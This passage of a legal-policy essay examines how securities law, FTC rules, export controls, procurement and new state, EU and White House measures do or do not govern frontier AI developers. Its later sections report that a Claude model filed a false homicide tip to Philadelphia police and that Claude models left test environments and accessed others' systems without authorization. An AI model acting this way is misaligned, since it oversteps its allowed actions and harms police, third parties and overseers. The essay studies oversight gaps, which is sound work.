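None of these laws applies simply because a model is dangerous. Medical device law comes closest to requiring tests before release, but it normally doesn't cover a developer that sells a general assistant and avoids medical claims. The hacking statute covers staff who deliberately use a model to break into someone's computer, but probably not a company whose model does so without being asked. Accountants have a body that inspects their work and AI auditors don't, but accountants check financial statements, not models. A judge can stop a deceptive practice, and Florida has asked one to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, but the state first had to find something OpenAI had already done wrong.

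### What a share offering makes a company disclose

Securities law currently binds Anthropic more firmly than any other existing law binds any of these developers, because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on October 26.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In an early amendment to the filing, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In a second amendment, on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in a technical report dated a day earlier, Anthropic said its newest model had not met the threshold, "though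 this assessment is uncertain". Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because the report concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research.

An investor's lawyer would still want to know how Anthropic reached each conclusion. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or omitted one that the rules required. The company is strictly liable. In 1995 Congress gave public companies a safe harbor for predictions but excluded initial public offerings. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even an honest opinion can mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion. A statement about "what we expect from future models" therefore carries more legal risk in this filing than in a blog post.

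The State of AI, a news site, argues that a prospectus changes the nature of Anthropic's warnings. For years the company could warn of catastrophe at little risk to itself, and the warnings helped its brand, but in a prospectus it is legally liable for how it describes risks to potential investors. The effect on candor was mixed. After a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic played down the danger, mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound like a normal company. Anthropic also described using AI to speed up AI research as central to its business, and said that it would lose to its rivals without it.

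Mowshowitz's reading fits the law's purpose of protecting people who buy shares. A company that tells them its product may cause a disaster has met its duty and can keep building the product. If a model endangered strangers but was unlikely to cost the company money, there might be little to disclose.

Securities law would give outsiders more information once Anthropic's shares traded publicly. The company would have to publish quarterly and annual reports, and disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it was material. The theft of a leading model's weights would almost certainly be material. A rival that stayed private would not have these obligations. The SEC would also have to be willing to enforce the rules, and it disowned its own messaging-app cases in 2026.

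### Published safety promises

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive statements by companies, including privately held ones, even when no law required them to speak. The FTC relied on this ban in the late 1990s, when the United States had no general privacy statute but many websites had begun to publish privacy policies. Starting with GeoCities in 1998, it charged companies that broke their own policies.

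Safety policies can be treated the same way. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and describes how external reviewers will examine them. If Anthropic falsely said that an outside reviewer had examined a report, the FTC would have a straightforward case.

A promise about future conduct is harder to enforce. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the 2023 version of the policy committed the company to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. Deception depends on whether a statement misled people when they relied on it, so a company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it has probably not deceived anyone. The FTC would also have to show that the promise affected customers' decisions.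 A pledge to pause might matter to a business choosing a supplier for sensitive work, but probably not to someone who wants help with a cover letter.

Companies can also protect themselves by promising less. Privacy lawyers learned to write policies that committed their clients to very little, and Section 5 does not prevent lawyers who write safety policies from doing the same.

### Reports under the Defense Production Act

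For about fifteen months, the federal government required reports from frontier developers by extending a Korean War statute. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model known at the time had used. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the models had performed in safety tests.

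The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president gather information, by inspection or subpoena if necessary, about whether industry can meet national defense needs. The link to AI was plausible, since the armed forces were buying AI and its misuse could threaten national security. But lawmakers had designed the power for studies of subjects such as steel capacity, and a company could have argued that the power did not extend to regular reports on a commercial chatbot. No court decided the question, and since the end of *Chevron* deference, a judge would do so without deferring to the Commerce Department.

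In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. On January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule, President Trump revoked the order that had created the reporting duty. The statute did not change, so a later president could bring the reports back just as quickly with a new order. The reports would give officials information about a model but no power to stop it. The criminal penalty for willfully refusing to report is also small, at up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

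The government can use the same Act to obtain AI as well as information about it. In February 2026 the Pentagon reportedly threatened to invoke the Act to make Anthropic supply models on the military's terms.

On June 2, 2026, Trump issued an order under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. According to PPC Land, a draft had proposed 90 days, but Trump delayed signing after the industry objected. The order disclaims any new "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Both this order and Biden's assume that officials should know about powerful models early, and PPC Land calls their logic structurally identical. However, Biden's order required companies to report to the government without giving officials access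 to the models, whereas Trump's allows for access but requires nothing of companies.

Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to prepare for classified benchmarking and suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. The administration finished the framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but did not publish it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. The advocates' objection is strong, because outsiders cannot tell whether a secret test is demanding.

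### Export controls and government contracts

In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to its export control list. Companies would have needed a license to send these weights to most countries. The department abandoned the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

A license can carry conditions, so the rule could have required developers to guard weights held abroad. It would not have covered a model that stayed on American servers, no matter how dangerous the model was or how carelessly the company used it. The rule also exempted published weights, although nobody can take weights back once they are published.

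Government contracts are a more flexible tool. Contractors that handle sensitive military information already have to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours. An agency could similarly write safety tests, audits or limits on internal use into its AI contracts. So far, the government has used procurement law on Anthropic for nearly the opposite purpose.

The dispute arose because Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the designations, which rested on two separate laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled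 that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported in November that the appeals ruling still stood and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

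Officials extended these laws too, applying rules aimed at sabotage in the supply of equipment to a supplier that openly stated what its product was not for. If the appeals ruling survives, a developer takes some risk by restricting how the government may use its model. The episode shows that procurement law can hurt a developer quickly. But its use depends entirely on what the government wants as a buyer, and a developer that sells nothing to the government can ignore it.

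### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about killings. Claude filled in the form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and adding that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

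The site's records marked the tip as spam, and it never went to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that notice to October 7, 81 days after the tip. Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described several such incidents without naming the organizations affected. The company said it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

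No rule seems to have required any of this:

| Rule | Notice it requires | Why it did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | To the state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | Nobody was hurt, and Claude did not deceive Anthropic to escape its controls |
| New York's RAISE Act | To the state, within 72 hours | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | To the European Commission's AI Office, without undue delay | No serious harm, and nothing happened in the EU |
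| SEC cybersecurity rule | To investors, within four business days of finding the incident material | Anthropic had no publicly traded shares |
| Pennsylvania's data-breach law | To people whose data someone took | Claude took no personal data |
| White House Accord | None | Companies signed it in September, and it does not mention notice to victims |

Pennsylvania's ban on false reports best describes what happened. It covers anyone who pretends to give the police information about an offense while knowing they have none. A person who typed Claude's words would probably have committed a crime. But the offense depends on what a person knew, and no one at Anthropic knew Claude was writing to the police.

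The hacking statute has a similar gap, and there the incidents were more serious. Anthropic had earlier disclosed four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The statute punishes intentional access, and the company had intended an exercise. Even these cases may fall outside California's reporting duty, because Anthropic said Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, and SB 53 otherwise requires injury or a catastrophe. Regulators could extend the brokers' rules to new media because those rules depend on what a message is about, but rules that depend on someone's knowledge or intention are much harder to extend to software that acts by itself.

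A faster notice rule would not have helped the police much. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell 2026), which draws on other press reports. At least 62 of the 81 days therefore passed before the company knew, leaving no more than 19. A 72-hour deadline running from discovery would have saved about 16 days at most. It might also have given a company some reason not to look hard for such incidents.

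The SEC and FINRA require firms to keep and review brokers' messages, but Anthropic had no similar duty to log and review what the model did. Anthropic must have kept some record of Claude's actions, since it eventually found the tip, but it chose what to keep and when to look. It also chose its own remedy, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

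### Laws written for frontier models

Three legislatures have written new duties for frontier developers, and the White House has negotiated a voluntary set:

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks the company | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The attorney general can sue, but nobody has to audit | $1 million per violation |
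| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents and test the model | The greater of €15 million and 3% of worldwide revenue, and removal from the market |
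| White House Accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | An auditor the company hires | None |

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The statute also forbids false or misleading statements about that risk or about compliance with the plan. This fills the gap in Section 5 because the state does not have to show that the statement mattered to customers.

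SB 53 is also unusual because it covers models that have not been released to the public. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The state exempted these summaries and the incident reports from its public records law, so Californians have little way to check whether officials read them.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the closest any American state came to having the power to halt a release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to drop the prohibition and make the bill more like California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's and added an office inside the Department of Financial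 Services, which already examines banks and insurers.

The European Union went furthest. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must reduce the risks, report serious incidents, secure the weights and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which no American regulator can do. These duties apply to models on the European market. The Act largely exempts research before release and some purely internal uses, so it too is poorly suited to regulating a powerful model that a company keeps for itself.

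All three laws use computing power to decide which models to cover. Wang and colleagues warned against relying on that kind of technical measure. California's legislators seem to have expected problems with it, because they told a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year.

### The White House Accord

Mascellino describes four layers in the two-page Accord: internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. In response to incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the controls should also ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. All three companies signed the Accord, along with Google, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Trump called it morally binding.

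The companies had no deadlines until December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), they agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no stated deadline for an auditor to finish and no indication of whether anyone will publish the result.

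Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that nobody checks the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a stricter rule, but the objection is sound. Congress created an inspector for accountants in 2002 after auditors paid by Enron and other companies approved misleading accounts. Under the Accord, an AI developer will choose and pay its own auditor, and there is not yet a professional standard for what that auditor must examine.

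Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes the Accord to mean that the United States will stick to self-regulation, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as including "police yourselves". Ordinary law could still give the Accord some force. A company that tells customers or investors that it has hired an independent auditor has made a statement of fact, and the FTC or SEC could act if the statement were false. The companies' written commitments could also be used against them, as brokers' written bans on texting became evidence that the brokers knew the rules.

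### Federal attempts to override the states

The Accord leaves the state laws in place, though the administration wants to eliminate some of them. Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. Because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override state laws the administration considers unduly burdensome.

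In June, Rep. Obernolte's office released *The Great American AI Act* (2026) as a discussion draft, which has no legal effect. It defines AI partly by function, as a system that performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight". This wording could stay useful longer than a threshold set in computing operations. California has prepared for a possible federal law by letting its emergency office accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting standard in place of the state's own.

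### Whether existing law should come first

Dickinson's defense of general law over technology-specific statutes is the best case for relying on old law. The SEC's storage rule for brokers supports it because the rule became dated, and a statute that specified the right safety test for a model in 2026 could be just as dated by 2030. Legislators also know little about which tests predict disaster. Officials can use existing powers quickly when they want to, as they did with the 2023 reporting order.

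Dickinson's argument supports the Accord less well than its defenders might suppose, because he also objects to informal regulation, and a confidential testing framework followed by a private meeting is very informal.

The opposite case is that a lawsuit after release comes too late. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that models can spread quickly to people who would misuse them. CGTN (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, responded to the June order by saying that the government must be able "to block the release" of systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told California Insider that the companies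 could not be trusted to act voluntarily. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation still saw the order as progress, telling NOTUS that it was an "immense shift" in the White House's tone on safety.

The two camps disagree mostly about which harms to plan for. Existing law deals well with false advertising and customers' financial losses, because someone can identify the victims and a court can order payment. It does little about stolen model weights or an accident inside a laboratory, because payment cannot undo the theft and outsiders may never hear of the accident.

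Aguirre's side still has to explain who would decide that a model is too dangerous, and on what evidence. Only the EU has given an authority that power, which the Commission has held for four months. Requiring logs, incident reports and outside inspection is easier to justify, because it does not depend on knowing in advance which test matters. Regulators have required much the same of brokers since 1940. A log that someone read would also have been more useful to the Philadelphia police than a power to halt.
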